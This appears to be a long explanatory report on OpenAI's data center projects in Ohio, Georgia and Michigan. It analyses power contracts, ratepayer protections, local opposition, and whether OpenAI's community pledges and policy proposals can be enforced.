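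The state attorney general approved the petition's title and summary in March, and the Ohio Ballot Board cleared it in April. Volunteers then had about three months to collect more than 413,000 valid signatures from half of Ohio's 88 counties, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026). By June they had 76,626, about 19% of the number required, and the sponsoring group, Conserve Ohio, said it would aim for the November 2027 ballot instead, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026).

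At the pace of those first months, the campaign would have roughly 400,000 to 550,000 signatures by July 2027. That might not be enough, because officials always reject some. Ohio also sets the requirement at 10% of the votes cast in the latest election for governor, so the campaign will need more signatures if turnout in November was higher than in 2022. But the local votes in November may bring it volunteers and money.

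If the amendment passed in November 2027, most of the Pike County buildings would probably not have been built yet. SB Energy could argue that the ban did not apply to projects already under way, or that Ohio could not enforce it on federal land, though the second argument would not protect the buildings on private land. When Attorney General Dave Yost certified the petition, he wrote in *Prohibition of Construction of a Data Center* (2026) that he was not affirming that the amendment was enforceable or constitutional.

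## Georgia and Michigan: the power contracts behind two projects

The Pike County campus is supposed to come with its own power plants, but OpenAI's projects in Effingham County, Georgia, and Saline Township, Michigan, will buy power from local utilities. The utilities' other customers have to rely on a contract to keep the costs off their bills. That contract is with OpenAI itself in Georgia and with an Oracle subsidiary in Michigan. Large parts of both contracts are secret.

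### Project Camellia

Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, arranged the first meeting between OpenAI and Effingham County's development authority on 30 October 2025, according to The Current GA's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026). The authority approved the deal on 21 July 2026, and OpenAI announced it the next day as Project Camellia. The campus near Savannah is to receive 3.2 GW in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). County leaders value it at $20 billion, while an OpenAI vice president put the full cost at more than $30 billion.

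According to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026), OpenAI is developing the campus itself instead of leasing space from another company. Its local affiliate, Octans Georgia, owns the land. Octans bought about 1,440 acres from the development authority, which has held about $350 million since the sale, according to The Current GA's *Effingham promises homeowner tax breaks from part of OpenAI windfall* (2026).

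That arrangement may not be final. The authority has to take back legal title to the land to give OpenAI a promised 15-year, 50% property tax break, though OpenAI would keep control of the land. OpenAI also said in July that it still had significant work to do on the financing and operating model, so an outside investor could end up owning the buildings. The November compact covers campuses OpenAI owns and operates, so it might then be unclear whether the compact applied to Camellia.

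The county has already received real money from the project, and OpenAI has promised more:

- **Land sale:** The authority proposes to stop collecting its own property tax for 15 years and to give $90 million to the county and its schools. With the tax cuts this would allow, the owner of a $300,000 home would save $720 a year for at least three years. About $131 million of the sale money would be left over.
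- **Payments in place of property tax:** The authority expects about $870 million over 15 years. Because OpenAI would pay half the normal rate, the tax break is worth roughly the same amount to the company.
- **Community benefits:** OpenAI promises $80 million over the life of the project. It had offered $20 million until shortly before the vote, and the larger figure is not in its agreement with the authority.
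- **Codex credits:** OpenAI promises up to $71 million in credits for its coding tool, at $100 per student. It would reach that total only if 710,000 students in Georgia claimed them.

The agreement with the authority commits OpenAI to 80 jobs in each of five construction phases, or 400 in all. OpenAI announced "thousands of construction and permanent on-site jobs", most of them presumably temporary.

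Camellia will use closed-loop cooling. OpenAI expects the campus, like the one in Pike County, to need only about as much water as an office building, which is plausible if air cools the outdoor equipment.

### Secrecy and opposition in Effingham County

Much of the local anger is about how officials made the deal. Brandt Herndon, who runs the development authority, was under an NDA with OpenAI until 13 July. The Effingham Herald reported that he said at a town hall in April that the authority was not actively considering a data center. But The Current GA found that he had been talking to OpenAI several times a week. The authority emailed notice of its July vote to seven people. Three OpenAI representatives and no members of the general public attended.

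County zoning already allowed data centers on the site without a public review. Opponents have filed three lawsuits. In one, the plaintiffs argue that the county should have held a hearing before it added data centers to the list of permitted uses, The Current GA (2026) reported. This suit may be the most dangerous of the three for OpenAI, because a loss could force the company to seek approval in public. The plaintiffs in the most recent suit allege conspiracy and racketeering.

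The county commission postponed its election-day vote on the site plan over noise and safety concerns, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* (2026). Residents had also questioned a federal permit to fill 72 acres of wetlands, according to the Herald's *Effingham County to Vote on OpenAI Data Center Plan on Election Day* (2026).

On 17 November the commissioners unanimously approved a revised plan, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026). OpenAI had extended a 20-foot earth bank and a strip of vegetation to reduce noise. *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (Van Brimmer, 2026) reported that the commissioners put off a moratorium on future data centers until January. OpenAI is preparing the site and plans to start construction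 in early 2027, but the county must first review a more detailed development plan.

### What OpenAI and Georgia Power agreed

Georgia Power and OpenAI sent a 100-page draft contract to the Georgia Public Service Commission on 15 July. Its terms are secret. Peter Hubbard, one of the five commissioners, told The Current GA that the commission could review the contract but not veto it.

The general rules for such contracts are public. Since January 2025, Georgia has had special terms for new customers that use 100 MW or more. They pay the normal rate or a minimum bill, whichever is higher. The minimum bill should recover what the utility spends on power plants and transmission to serve them. A customer that leaves early still owes the minimum bill for the rest of the contract.

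OpenAI overstates the protection when it says that under these rules its costs "cannot be passed on to existing ratepayers". According to a letter from the environmental group NRDC and two allied organizations (2026), the rules direct Georgia Power to use its discretion "in a manner designed to protect existing customers". The utility sets the contract's length and minimum bill. If the contract is too short or the minimum bill too small, other customers could have to make up the difference.

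NRDC and its allies asked the commission's staff to object to the contract unless it had stronger protections. They want a term of at least 20 years, a minimum bill based on at least 80% of the power reserved, and collateral in the form of cash or a bank's letter of credit. The contract may already meet some of these demands, but outsiders cannot check because Georgia Power redacted all of it.

The best-known term is the curtailment clause, which lets Georgia Power cut the campus's supply by up to 1,000 MW, about 31% of the full 3.2 GW, when demand is high. According to Data Centre Magazine's *OpenAI*, Georgia Power calls it a 25-year arrangement and one of the largest commitments of its kind at a single US site.

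The clause could save a lot of money because a utility needs enough power plants to meet its highest hour of demand. If Georgia Power can rely on the full cut, it has to plan for only 2.2 GW for the project at that hour. How much it can rely on the cut depends on how often it may use the clause and for how long, and neither is public. A two-hour limit, for example, would help little on a winter morning when demand stays high for five hours.

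The clause could also reduce OpenAI's share of the cost of the plants that Georgia Power does build, because Georgia divides generation costs by each customer class's demand at the monthly peaks. NRDC estimates that this method could assign households roughly half the cost of the new plants, and their share would grow if the campus cut its demand during those peaks. A high enough minimum bill would prevent this, but the contract would have to set it separately from the usual formula.

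### Saline Township and the Michigan approvals

OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Related Digital are building a 1.4 GW data center on a 575-acre site south of Ann Arbor. Bridge Michigan put its cost at $7 billion and the number of permanent jobs at 450. The township first tried to stop it, and the state's attorney general is still fighting over its power supply:

- **September 2025:** The township board refused to rezone the farmland. Related Digital and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land.
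- **October 2025:** The township settled and let the project go ahead. On 31 October, the day after the companies announced the data center, the utility DTE Electric asked the state to approve two power contracts.
- **18 December 2025:** The Michigan Public Service Commission approved the contracts with conditions.
- **27 March 2026:** The commission refused to reopen the case and approved the first 332 MW of batteries for the project.
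- **April 2026:** Attorney General Dana Nessel, a Democrat, announced an appeal, and environmental groups appealed separately.
- **6 August 2026:** Nessel and the environmental groups filed their briefs in the Michigan Court of Appeals.

Michigan law does not let a township completely ban a land use for which there is a demonstrated need, so a small township that refuses a large project risks an expensive lawsuit it might lose. Saline Township's board has since approved a property tax break for the data center, which a resident is challenging, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026).

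The state commission could not have rejected the site, because it regulates rates and service, not where data centers go. It reviewed the contracts in seven weeks without a contested case, a trial-like procedure in which other parties can see evidence and question witnesses. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that DTE had said the contracts could be canceled if the commission did not approve them by 5 December, but later told investors that it expected approval on 18 December. Nessel called the deadline a "pressure tactic".

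The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025) gives the main terms of DTE's contracts with Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary. Green Chile must stay under contract for at least 19 years and pay for at least 80% of the power it reserves. If it leaves early, it owes up to ten years of minimum payments. Over 15 years, it will also pay for 1,383 MW of batteries that DTE will own.

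The commission added two conditions. If DTE has to cut power in an emergency, it must cut off the data center before other customers, and it must bear any costs it cannot recover from Green Chile. The emergency condition will probably matter less than Georgia's curtailment clause because Michigan has not had to cut off customers for lack of generation since its regional power market began.

### Will other DTE customers pay?

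DTE says its other customers will save money because the data center would contribute to fixed costs they now pay alone. The net benefit it calculated for them, about $300 million, is for the peak year. DTE projected almost no benefit in 2026, nearly $300 million in 2029 and a decline from 2030, according to the Michigan Environmental Council, Natural Resources Defense Council and Sierra Club's *Brief of Appellants* (2026).

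Other customers will help pay for the equipment in the meantime. DTE has to build a $300 million substation for the data center. The property's owner is advancing $40 million, and DTE plans to recover the other $260 million through rates that all its customers pay. It will recover another $200 million for transmission upgrades in a similar way. The data center will pay these rates too, so other customers will not bear the full $460 million. Together, the two investments would at first add about $65 million a year to DTE's charges.

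The batteries only store electricity, so DTE will need more fuel or purchased power, and all customers share those costs. Michigan requires utilities to get 60% of the electricity they sell from renewable sources by 2035. DTE estimated that meeting this requirement for the data center with solar alone would take 3.2 GW of new capacity, but its savings calculation assumed about 1.8 GW.

The 1.8 GW assumption might have a good explanation, such as plans to also use wind power. Nobody outside DTE and the commission can check, because the calculation is not in the public record. The commission's staff viewed it, along with the full contracts, on a read-only website run by DTE. The environmental groups say reviewers normally get such models in a form that lets them test the formulas.

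The central issue in the appeal is whether the commission was allowed to skip a contested case. State law lets it do so only if a change "will not result in an increase in the cost of service" to the utility's customers. The commission found that revenue from the data center would exceed the added costs. It also relied on a 1997 court ruling to argue that a possible rate increase in a later case did not count.

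The appellants' best evidence comes from DTE's own projections. Some businesses buy electricity from another supplier and pay DTE only to deliver it. DTE's figures show delivery charges rising for everyone and generation charges falling, so these businesses would get the increase without the savings. Households might still pay less overall, but the law refers to customers generally. The appellants also argue that the 1997 ruling has lost much of its force, because it deferred to the commission's reading of the law and Michigan's Supreme Court ended that practice in 2008.

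Nessel's other complaint is that DTE never properly accepted the commission's conditions. The commission had ordered DTE to confirm in writing that the data center's payments would cover the cost of serving it. In the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Motion to Reopen Conditional Approval* (2026), she described DTE's reply as a counterproposal with weaker protection for customers. The commission disagreed, and the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC goes big on batteries* (2026) calls its safeguards the strongest in the country.

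Nessel wants the court to cancel the approval and send the contracts back for a full hearing, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval* (2026). An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the commission's order, and construction has continued. Epoch AI found foundation work at the site in April. If the appellants win, the more likely result is a change in the contract terms, because the companies will have spent a great deal on the site by then.

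Term limits require Nessel to leave office on 1 January 2027, and her successor could drop the state's appeal. Planet Detroit (2026) reported that the case would still continue, because the environmental groups are separate appellants.

Nessel is not singling out OpenAI. On 30 October she also challenged the approval of DTE's contracts for a Google data center, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Challenges MPSC Approval of DTE’s Google Data Center Contracts* (2026).

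### The two contracts compared

| Term | Georgia | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | OpenAI | Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary |
| Power | 3.2 GW | 1.383 GW |
| Length | Secret; curtailment arrangement lasts 25 years | At least 19 years |
| Minimum payment | Required by state rules; amount secret | 80% of reserved power |
| Exit fee | Minimum bill for the rest of the contract | Up to 10 years of minimum payments |
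| Collateral | Secret | Guarantee from the parent company |
| Curtailment | Up to 1,000 MW when demand is high | Data center cut off first in an emergency |
| New plants and batteries | OpenAI promises to pay the full cost of serving it; method secret | Green Chile pays for batteries; all customers share added fuel and renewable energy costs |
| Lines and substations | OpenAI promises to pay the full cost; method secret | $40 million advance; DTE recovers the other $460 million through general rates |
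| Hidden from the public | The entire contract | Many contract terms and the savings calculation |

Michigan's contracts are much easier to assess, even with the redactions. Georgia's contract could be better for ratepayers, but they have to take the word of the two companies that signed it.

### If the project stops halfway

Suppose each customer leaves four years into its contract, with half the buildings finished. The utility has already spent most of the money on equipment for the full campus.

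In Michigan, 15 years of a 19-year contract would remain, but Green Chile would owe at most ten years of minimum payments. Those payments might still cover the substation and transmission lines. If each annual payment included $46 million for that equipment, ten would recover $460 million before interest and DTE's return. The battery agreement has its own exit payment, and DTE could use the batteries for other customers.

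If the payments fell short, DTE's shareholders would be the next to bear the costs. Commission chair Dan Scripps said customers would be protected even if AI proved to be a bubble and the demand never came, WXYZ reported. But the environmental groups argue that the commission only "cautioned" DTE about unrecovered costs and that this caution may not be enforceable. To protect customers, a future commission would have to refuse DTE's request to put those costs into rates, probably over the company's objections.

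In Georgia, if the contract lasts 25 years, OpenAI would owe minimum bills for all 21 remaining years. On paper, this is stronger than Michigan's ten-year limit. Some of the cost of the new power plants would still be uncovered if they took 30 years or more to pay off, and the minimum bill might be too low to begin with.

Both exit fees could also be much smaller if the minimum payment grows only as buildings open. A company that left with half the campus finished might then owe half as much, even though the utility had built for the whole campus. NRDC wants Georgia's contract to protect customers during construction, but those terms are not public in either state.

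The larger concern in Georgia is whether OpenAI could pay. It would be most likely to cancel Camellia if demand for AI were weaker than expected, which is also when it would be short of cash. Supplying 2.2 GW from new gas plants would cost about $8 billion at the Pike County plants' price per gigawatt. For comparison, Virginia requires Dominion's large customers to post $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt, with a discount of up to 70% for good credit. For 3.2 GW, that would be between $1.4 billion and $4.8 billion. Even $4.8 billion would not cover the cost of the plants, although Georgia Power could probably find other customers for some of their output.

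In Michigan, Green Chile would still owe DTE even if OpenAI dropped out entirely. The guarantee from its parent, Oracle, is valuable as long as Oracle is healthy, but Oracle depends on AI too. Six weeks before accepting the guarantee, the commission decided that another Michigan utility, Consumers Energy, should generally require cash or a bank's letter of credit from data centers. With a letter of credit, the bank would have to pay even if Oracle could not. The appellants say the commission never properly explained why it treated the two utilities differently, which is one of their better arguments.

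### Democrats on both sides

Georgia elected Keisha Lance Bottoms, a Democrat, as governor, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026). *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that she, like the governors-elect of Texas and Ohio, had promised to reexamine data center expansion. She has limited influence over the power contract because Georgia's voters elect the utility commissioners.

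A year earlier, in November 2025, those voters had elected two Democrats, including Hubbard, to the commission after public anger over the cost of Georgia Power's nuclear plants. But in December, eleven days before the two were sworn in, the Republican-dominated commission approved the utility's plan to expand for data centers.

Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat who was not on the ballot in November, went further and named OpenAI's project. He visited the site and called for a statewide moratorium that would exempt only projects meeting five conditions, according to his office's *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*. Camellia would probably fail at least two of them, the bans on NDAs and on "sweetheart tax giveaways". But as a US senator, Warnock cannot impose a state moratorium.

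Abdul El-Sayed, who won the US Senate race in Michigan, said "People really effing hate data centers," Gioino reported. That is a fair reading of the polls, but the remark does not indicate what he would do about Saline Township, and a senator has no vote on DTE's contracts.

Michigan's Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, wrote to the commission in December 2025 to support the contracts, two weeks before it approved them. The environmental groups called her letter rare, if not unprecedented, and pointed out that she had appointed all three commissioners. Building-trades unions also generally favor data centers, because construction provides far more work than the 450 permanent jobs expected in Saline Township.

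Opponents gained little from Effingham's local elections. Their write-in candidate received almost 1,000 votes in a county of about 75,000 people, though write-in campaigns rarely do well. Commissioner Roger Burdette, whose district includes the site, said after the November site plan vote that he also often heard from residents who supported OpenAI. The moratorium commissioners will consider in January would apply only to future projects.

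## OpenAI's commitments to communities and who can enforce them

Effingham County can hold OpenAI to its approved site plan, and Georgia Power can hold it to the electricity contract. OpenAI made many of its other promises to host communities in public pledges, starting with one from January 2026, and those promises are in neither document.

In its Stargate Community statement that month, OpenAI promised to pay its own way on energy so that its operations "don't increase your electricity prices". Every Stargate site, including those that partners build and own, would have a plan based on local concerns. Depending on the region, a project might pay for its own power plants and batteries, or for additions to the utility's system. OpenAI also said it would look for ways to cut its power use when the grid was strained, favor low-water cooling, and open training centers called OpenAI Academies,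 beginning in Abilene.

The promise about prices was ambitious, since keeping wholesale prices from rising could require enough new supply to offset the whole campus's demand. Not all of OpenAI's own examples went that far. In Milam County, SB Energy planned to build generation and storage for "the majority" of the campus's power, and the grid would presumably supply the rest.

It would also be hard to prove that OpenAI had broken the promise. OpenAI wrote that the Saline Township power deal was "designed to help ensure" no effect on the rates of DTE's existing customers. Outsiders can't check the effect on rates because DTE's full calculation is secret.

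### Microsoft's pledge and the White House pledge

Microsoft had made a similar pledge earlier in January. It was under pressure from the White House, according to *OpenAI pledges to cover energy costs as Stargate project expands*. In its five-part plan, Microsoft also promised not to ask towns for property tax cuts. OpenAI made no such promise and later negotiated a 50% tax break in Effingham County. Microsoft's commitments also apply to the campuses it builds for OpenAI, according to OpenAI's January statement, so they should cover the one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin.

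On 4 March, President Trump announced a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) lists the pledge's terms. The companies would "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their data centers, cover the cost of connecting them, and pay for the power and equipment whether they used it or not. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and to make backup generators available in emergencies.

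The March pledge left open which data centers it covered. Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug* asked whether it applied to sites already running or under construction. Abe Silverman, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought the companies could read it as exempting existing data centers. They could also read it as a promise to leave ratepayers no worse off than if the AI boom had never happened, which would cost the companies far more.

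### What OpenAI added in November

The National Community Compact of 5 November is more detailed than either earlier pledge. The table compares it with the January statement and takes the wording of OpenAI's announcement from Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026).

| Subject | January | November |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Pay its own way so that prices don't rise | Pay the full cost of its electricity and the infrastructure needed to serve it |
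| Delay or cancellation | Nothing | Financial assurances before major spending begins |
| Water | Favor closed-loop or low-water cooling | The same, plus a water plan and published water use for each site |
| Noise | Nothing | Independent studies before operations begin and every year afterward |
| Secrecy | Nothing | No NDAs with public officials, with some exceptions |
| Jobs | Training centers and work with unions | Published job forecasts and annual reports on hiring and apprenticeships |
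| Local input | A plan for every Stargate site | A local compact for each future campus that OpenAI owns and operates |
| Follow-up | Nothing | A local contact for the life of the campus and a public report every year |

OpenAI had already made some of these promises to particular states. In July, Data Centre Magazine reported that OpenAI planned annual independent audits in Georgia. In August, OpenAI promised a yearly report on hiring, community investment, water and energy in Ohio. The Georgia promise was stronger on independent checks, which the November announcement mentions only for noise.

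OpenAI's November promise on electricity is weaker than its January one because it omits the line about household bills. If OpenAI pays for all the power it uses in a region that is short of it, and everyone's price still goes up, it will have kept the November promise but broken the January one. OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn the January promise, and in March it agreed to bring new power generation. But the omission suggests that it does not want to be judged on household bills.

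The financial assurances are probably the most valuable addition. Klaus and MacCarthy cite an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the large data centers announced for 2026 might never open. Cash or a bank guarantee would protect customers even if OpenAI ran out of money. As announced, the commitment specifies neither the amount nor the form of the assurance. Supplying Camellia could require about $8 billion of gas plants, so a $100 million guarantee would protect customers far less than a $5 billion one.

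It is also unclear whose "major spending" OpenAI means. To protect ratepayers, the assurance has to come before the utility starts spending on power lines and plants, which can be long before OpenAI constructs a building.

A noise study released just before a data center opens can lead to better fans or a higher wall, but not to a different site. Deutscher reported that OpenAI would release noise projections and construction plans before construction starts. The announcement promises plans and independent studies only "before operations begin". If both are right, residents will get noise projections while the design can still change and an independent study later.

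OpenAI's NDA promise responds to a complaint that the company helped create in Effingham County, where the head of the development authority was under an NDA until eight days before the vote. Sataua (2026), in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*, described it as a promise not to require officials to sign NDAs as a condition of talks. The announcement is broader and rules out any use of NDAs with public officials.

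OpenAI can still seek protection for trade secrets and "competitively sensitive information". A developer looking for land could say its identity is competitively sensitive, since landowners might raise their prices if they knew who was buying. If OpenAI used the exception that way, residents could again learn the tenant's name only days before a vote. The promise also covers only public officials, not utilities, so it would not have opened the Georgia Power contract to the public.

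### Which sites the compact covers

The compact applies to every "future compute campus OpenAI owns and operates". A campus therefore has to pass two tests, and most of OpenAI's projects fail at least one of them:

- Pike County is mostly still to be built, but SB Energy will own and operate the data center, as Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* also reported. The compact does not cover it.
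- Abilene is already running, and other companies own the buildings and the chips. It fails both tests.
- Shackelford County, Milam County, Saline Township and the other Stargate sites under way are partner projects, so they fail the ownership test even if "future" includes unfinished buildings.
- Effingham County is the best candidate, because construction has not started and an OpenAI affiliate owns the land, but an outside investor could still end up owning the buildings.

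If the compact covers the Effingham County campus, it applies to 3.2 GW. The seven Stargate sites, Effingham County and Pike County come to about 24 GW of total facility power, assuming Epoch AI's usual multiplier for Pike County. The compact would then apply to about 13% of that capacity, and to none of it if the Effingham County campus changed owners.

OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly how the wording applies to leased sites or to projects it had already announced. When it launched the compact, it also cited $6 million that it and SB Energy will put toward childcare in Pike County, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). This made the question more confusing, because a Piketon resident could reasonably think the whole compact applied to the local data center.

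A fair argument for the narrow scope is that OpenAI can't promise that a building's owner will publish noise studies or post collateral if it has no control over the owner. But leasing about 8 GW for 20 years gives OpenAI plenty of leverage to put such terms in the lease. Some of the promises also have little to do with ownership. OpenAI could appoint a local contact, report on its own hiring and refuse to sign NDAs at every site it uses.

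In January, OpenAI quoted the mayor of Abilene as saying that the data center there would use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. Residents could check this claim against published meter readings, but the November promise to publish them does not cover Abilene.

The January pledge does cover partner-built Stargate sites, so residents there still have its broader but vaguer promise on electricity. OpenAI has also promised an Ohio Community Compact that would turn its August principles into "specific, public measures". The compact could fill most of the gap in Pike County if it includes the November terms and SB Energy agrees to them.

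### The rules OpenAI wants for every developer

OpenAI published the Compute Campus Policy Blueprint with the compact. It asks governments to make some of the same commitments mandatory, whoever builds the data center. According to EconoTimes and Deutscher, the main requests are:

- Congress should speed up transmission upgrades, and restore and expand tax incentives for clean electricity.
- State utility commissions should require large customers to protect other ratepayers if a project is delayed, reduced or canceled.
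- Lawmakers should make developers cover their electricity costs and limit their use of NDAs.
- Data centers that can safely cut their power use when supplies are short should find it easier to connect to the grid.
- Developers should report publicly on water, energy, noise and hiring.
- Governments that give tax breaks should publish the terms, set measurable commitments and have a way to recover the money if the developer falls short.

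These rules would help most of OpenAI's host communities more than the compact would, because they would also bind OpenAI's partners, including Crusoe, Vantage and SB Energy. But the rules could exempt projects that already have permits or power contracts, in which case little would change in Abilene and perhaps Saline Township.

The rules would also bind competitors, some of which have already made similar promises. Google pledged on 5 November to cover the electricity and grid costs of a $17 billion data center in Wyoming, Deutscher reported, and Anthropic made a comparable commitment in February. The rules would matter more for smaller developers that have never signed a pledge. A collateral requirement could keep out speculative projects, which would help ratepayers, but it could also keep out honest companies that can't tie up a few hundred million dollars.

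Easier grid connections for flexible data centers would probably suit OpenAI, which has agreed to let Georgia Power cut its supply by up to 1,000 MW. OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, released on 2 November, the day before the election, announced a program to seek similar arrangements at other future campuses. The program is self-interested, but it isn't a bad idea, since a campus that reliably cuts its demand needs fewer new power plants.

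OpenAI's request for clean energy incentives is harder to reconcile with its promise to pay its own way. Tax credits would shift some of the cost of new supply from electricity customers to taxpayers, who are largely the same people. The argument for the credits is that extra supply benefits every customer, including those far from any data center.

States would have to do most of the work, and Klaus and MacCarthy note that only a few have adopted even parts of the March pledge. In 2026 the Georgia legislature considered but did not pass a bill to stop utilities from charging regular customers for the costs of large data centers. OpenAI's public support for such a bill would be better evidence of its intentions than a general policy paper.

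### Who could enforce each promise

No one outside OpenAI can clearly enforce the compact as a whole. A public pledge is not normally a contract, because the people who read it have given nothing in return. A county that spent money in reliance on a specific promise might have a claim, and a state attorney general could try to treat a false statement as a deceptive business practice. Both would be difficult cases. In practice, a promise is enforceable only where a contract, permit or regulation repeats it:

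| Promise | Who could act | Evidence of a breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the full cost of power and infrastructure | The utility or state commission, under the power contract | A rate case in which other customers pay for the project's equipment | Payments or disconnection under the contract |
| Give financial assurances | The utility or commission, if the contract or tariff requires them | The utility starts building without cash, a letter of credit or a guarantee | The utility can stop work or refuse service |
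| Plan and publish water use | The water supplier or a permitting agency, but only for limits on use | Meter readings above the limit, or no published figures | Fines for excess use; none for failing to publish |
| Publish noise studies | The county, if its site plan or noise rules require them | Missing studies, or measurements above the legal limit | Local fines or orders, if the rules allow them |
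| Avoid NDAs | Usually nobody, unless the state bans them | A signed NDA released under a public records law | Usually only bad publicity |
| Report on jobs | A development authority, if its tax agreement covers jobs | Payroll records that contradict the report | Loss of part of the tax break, if the agreement allows it |
| Provide a local contact and annual reports | Usually nobody | Unanswered questions or a missing report | Usually only bad publicity |

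OpenAI's promise to pay the full cost of its power matters most for electric bills and is the hardest to check. Anyone who looks for an annual report can tell if it is missing, but to check what OpenAI pays for power in Georgia, a resident would need the contract that Georgia Power has redacted.

The gifts are easier to verify. Sataua reported that OpenAI has promised $4.8 million for free school meals for all 14,000 students in Effingham County, which works out to about $343 per student. Parents will notice if they still have to pay for meals. But a company could deliver every gift on time and still leave ratepayers with a much larger bill.

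### A pledge, a contract and a regulator's order

In Effingham County, OpenAI's agreement with the development authority commits it to 400 jobs, so the authority can check the number and use whatever remedies the agreement contains. OpenAI's $80 million in community benefits is only a public promise, because the agreement doesn't include the final figure. If OpenAI paid half and stopped, the county might have no obvious way to collect the rest.

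A contract can also bind the campus's next owner. The compact depends on OpenAI owning the campus, so a sale could end its obligations. A local government can avoid this with a contract that requires any buyer to take on the same duties or attaches them to the land. But it has to negotiate well, which is difficult for a rural county facing a company with far more lawyers, and it can't set electricity rates through the contract.

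Utilities and their regulators set those rates. Harvard's Salata Institute, discussing a press conference on data center costs, argued that nothing takes effect until utilities file signed contracts and regulators approve them. As customers, data centers can offer to pay more, but the utility writes the terms.

Virginia's rules show what a regulator can require. In November 2025, the State Corporation Commission created a separate rate class for customers that demand 25 MW or more. The class takes effect on 1 January 2027. These customers will have to sign contracts for at least 14 years, post collateral, and pay at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution costs and 60% of their generation costs, even if they use no power. Klaus and MacCarthy reported that Travis Kavulla, a former Montana regulator, thinks the rules may need further changes before data centers pay everything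 they cost the system.

On paper, then, OpenAI's promise of 100% is better than Virginia's minimum. Suppose it costs a utility $100 million a year to provide the wires for a campus and $300 million a year to provide the power plants, and the campus closes early:

- Under the pledge, OpenAI pays $400 million a year if it keeps its word and nothing if it doesn't.
- Under Virginia's minimums, it owes $85 million for the wires and $180 million for the plants, or $265 million a year until the contract ends.

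If the utility were certain to collect the $265 million, the pledge would be worth more to other customers only if OpenAI had at least a 66% chance of paying in full. That is a lot to expect, because a campus is most likely to close when AI revenue has disappointed. The comparison slightly understates the order's weaknesses. A bankrupt company may not pay what it owes under a contract either, so the order's advantage over the pledge comes from the collateral.

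A regulator's order covers less than a pledge, however. A utility commission usually has no say over truck traffic, NDAs or hiring. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has proposed a way around this limit. In June he announced standards that cover generation costs and environmental concerns, and his administration wants to make the state's data center tax exemption conditional on meeting them. Klaus and MacCarthy put the exemption's projected cost at more than $517 million a year by 2030–31. Losing a share of that would be a serious penalty, and the state could impose it without suing.

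### Critics' objections and the new name

The most common criticism of such pledges is that companies can ignore them. CEPR, a progressive think tank, called the March pledge "a pinky swear with no enforcement mechanisms". OpenAI partly agrees. In November it argued that voluntary promises in general need the support of federal, state and local rules, according to EconoTimes. This is a decent answer for future projects, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI hasn't already put the compact's terms into binding agreements at its existing ones, which it could do without a new law.

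Another criticism is that OpenAI became concerned about communities only when voters turned against data centers. *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026) described an industry "scrambling" after the vote. OpenAI says it was already working on the pledges before the election, according to *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact* (Moon, 2026). The record supports this. In August, for example, OpenAI told Governor Abbott that AI infrastructure should "pay its own way". But Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, presented the compact as a response to the vote, writing on LinkedIn that voters had made their concerns clear and OpenAI needed to "respond with concrete action". OpenAI probably had most of the text ready before the election and timed its release to follow the vote.

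The name "compute campus" also predates the vote. *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (Hale, 2026) reported the plan on 2 November, and OpenAI had been calling its sites "campuses" since at least January. The company argues that the term fits because the sites' economic role extends beyond the buildings, with specialized equipment and regular hardware upgrades creating lasting demand for skilled workers and local suppliers.

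Allen Adamson, a brand strategist, told Sataua that "a campus implies a university, not a warehouse". Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the term might confuse residents at first but would not change how they felt about "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood".

The job numbers support the critics. OpenAI's agreement in Effingham County commits it to 400 jobs on about 1,440 acres, or one job for every 3.6 acres. A university of that size would employ thousands of people. But the 400 is a minimum and may not include contractors who come to replace chips, so OpenAI's argument about upgrades could still be right. Its promised hiring reports would help settle this if they separated permanent local jobs from short visits by outside crews.

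A deeper problem for OpenAI is that many opponents may not want better terms. Only 15% of the people who told Gallup they opposed a data center in their area gave higher utility bills or energy costs as a reason, according to Klaus and MacCarthy. Half mentioned the effect on resources and 22% mentioned quality of life, so the November promises on water and noise address more of the opposition than the January pledge did. But 14% cited negative views of AI itself, and a water plan won't satisfy them. Lehane acknowledged something similar when he called data centers a proxy for worries about affordability, corporate power and the loss of local control.

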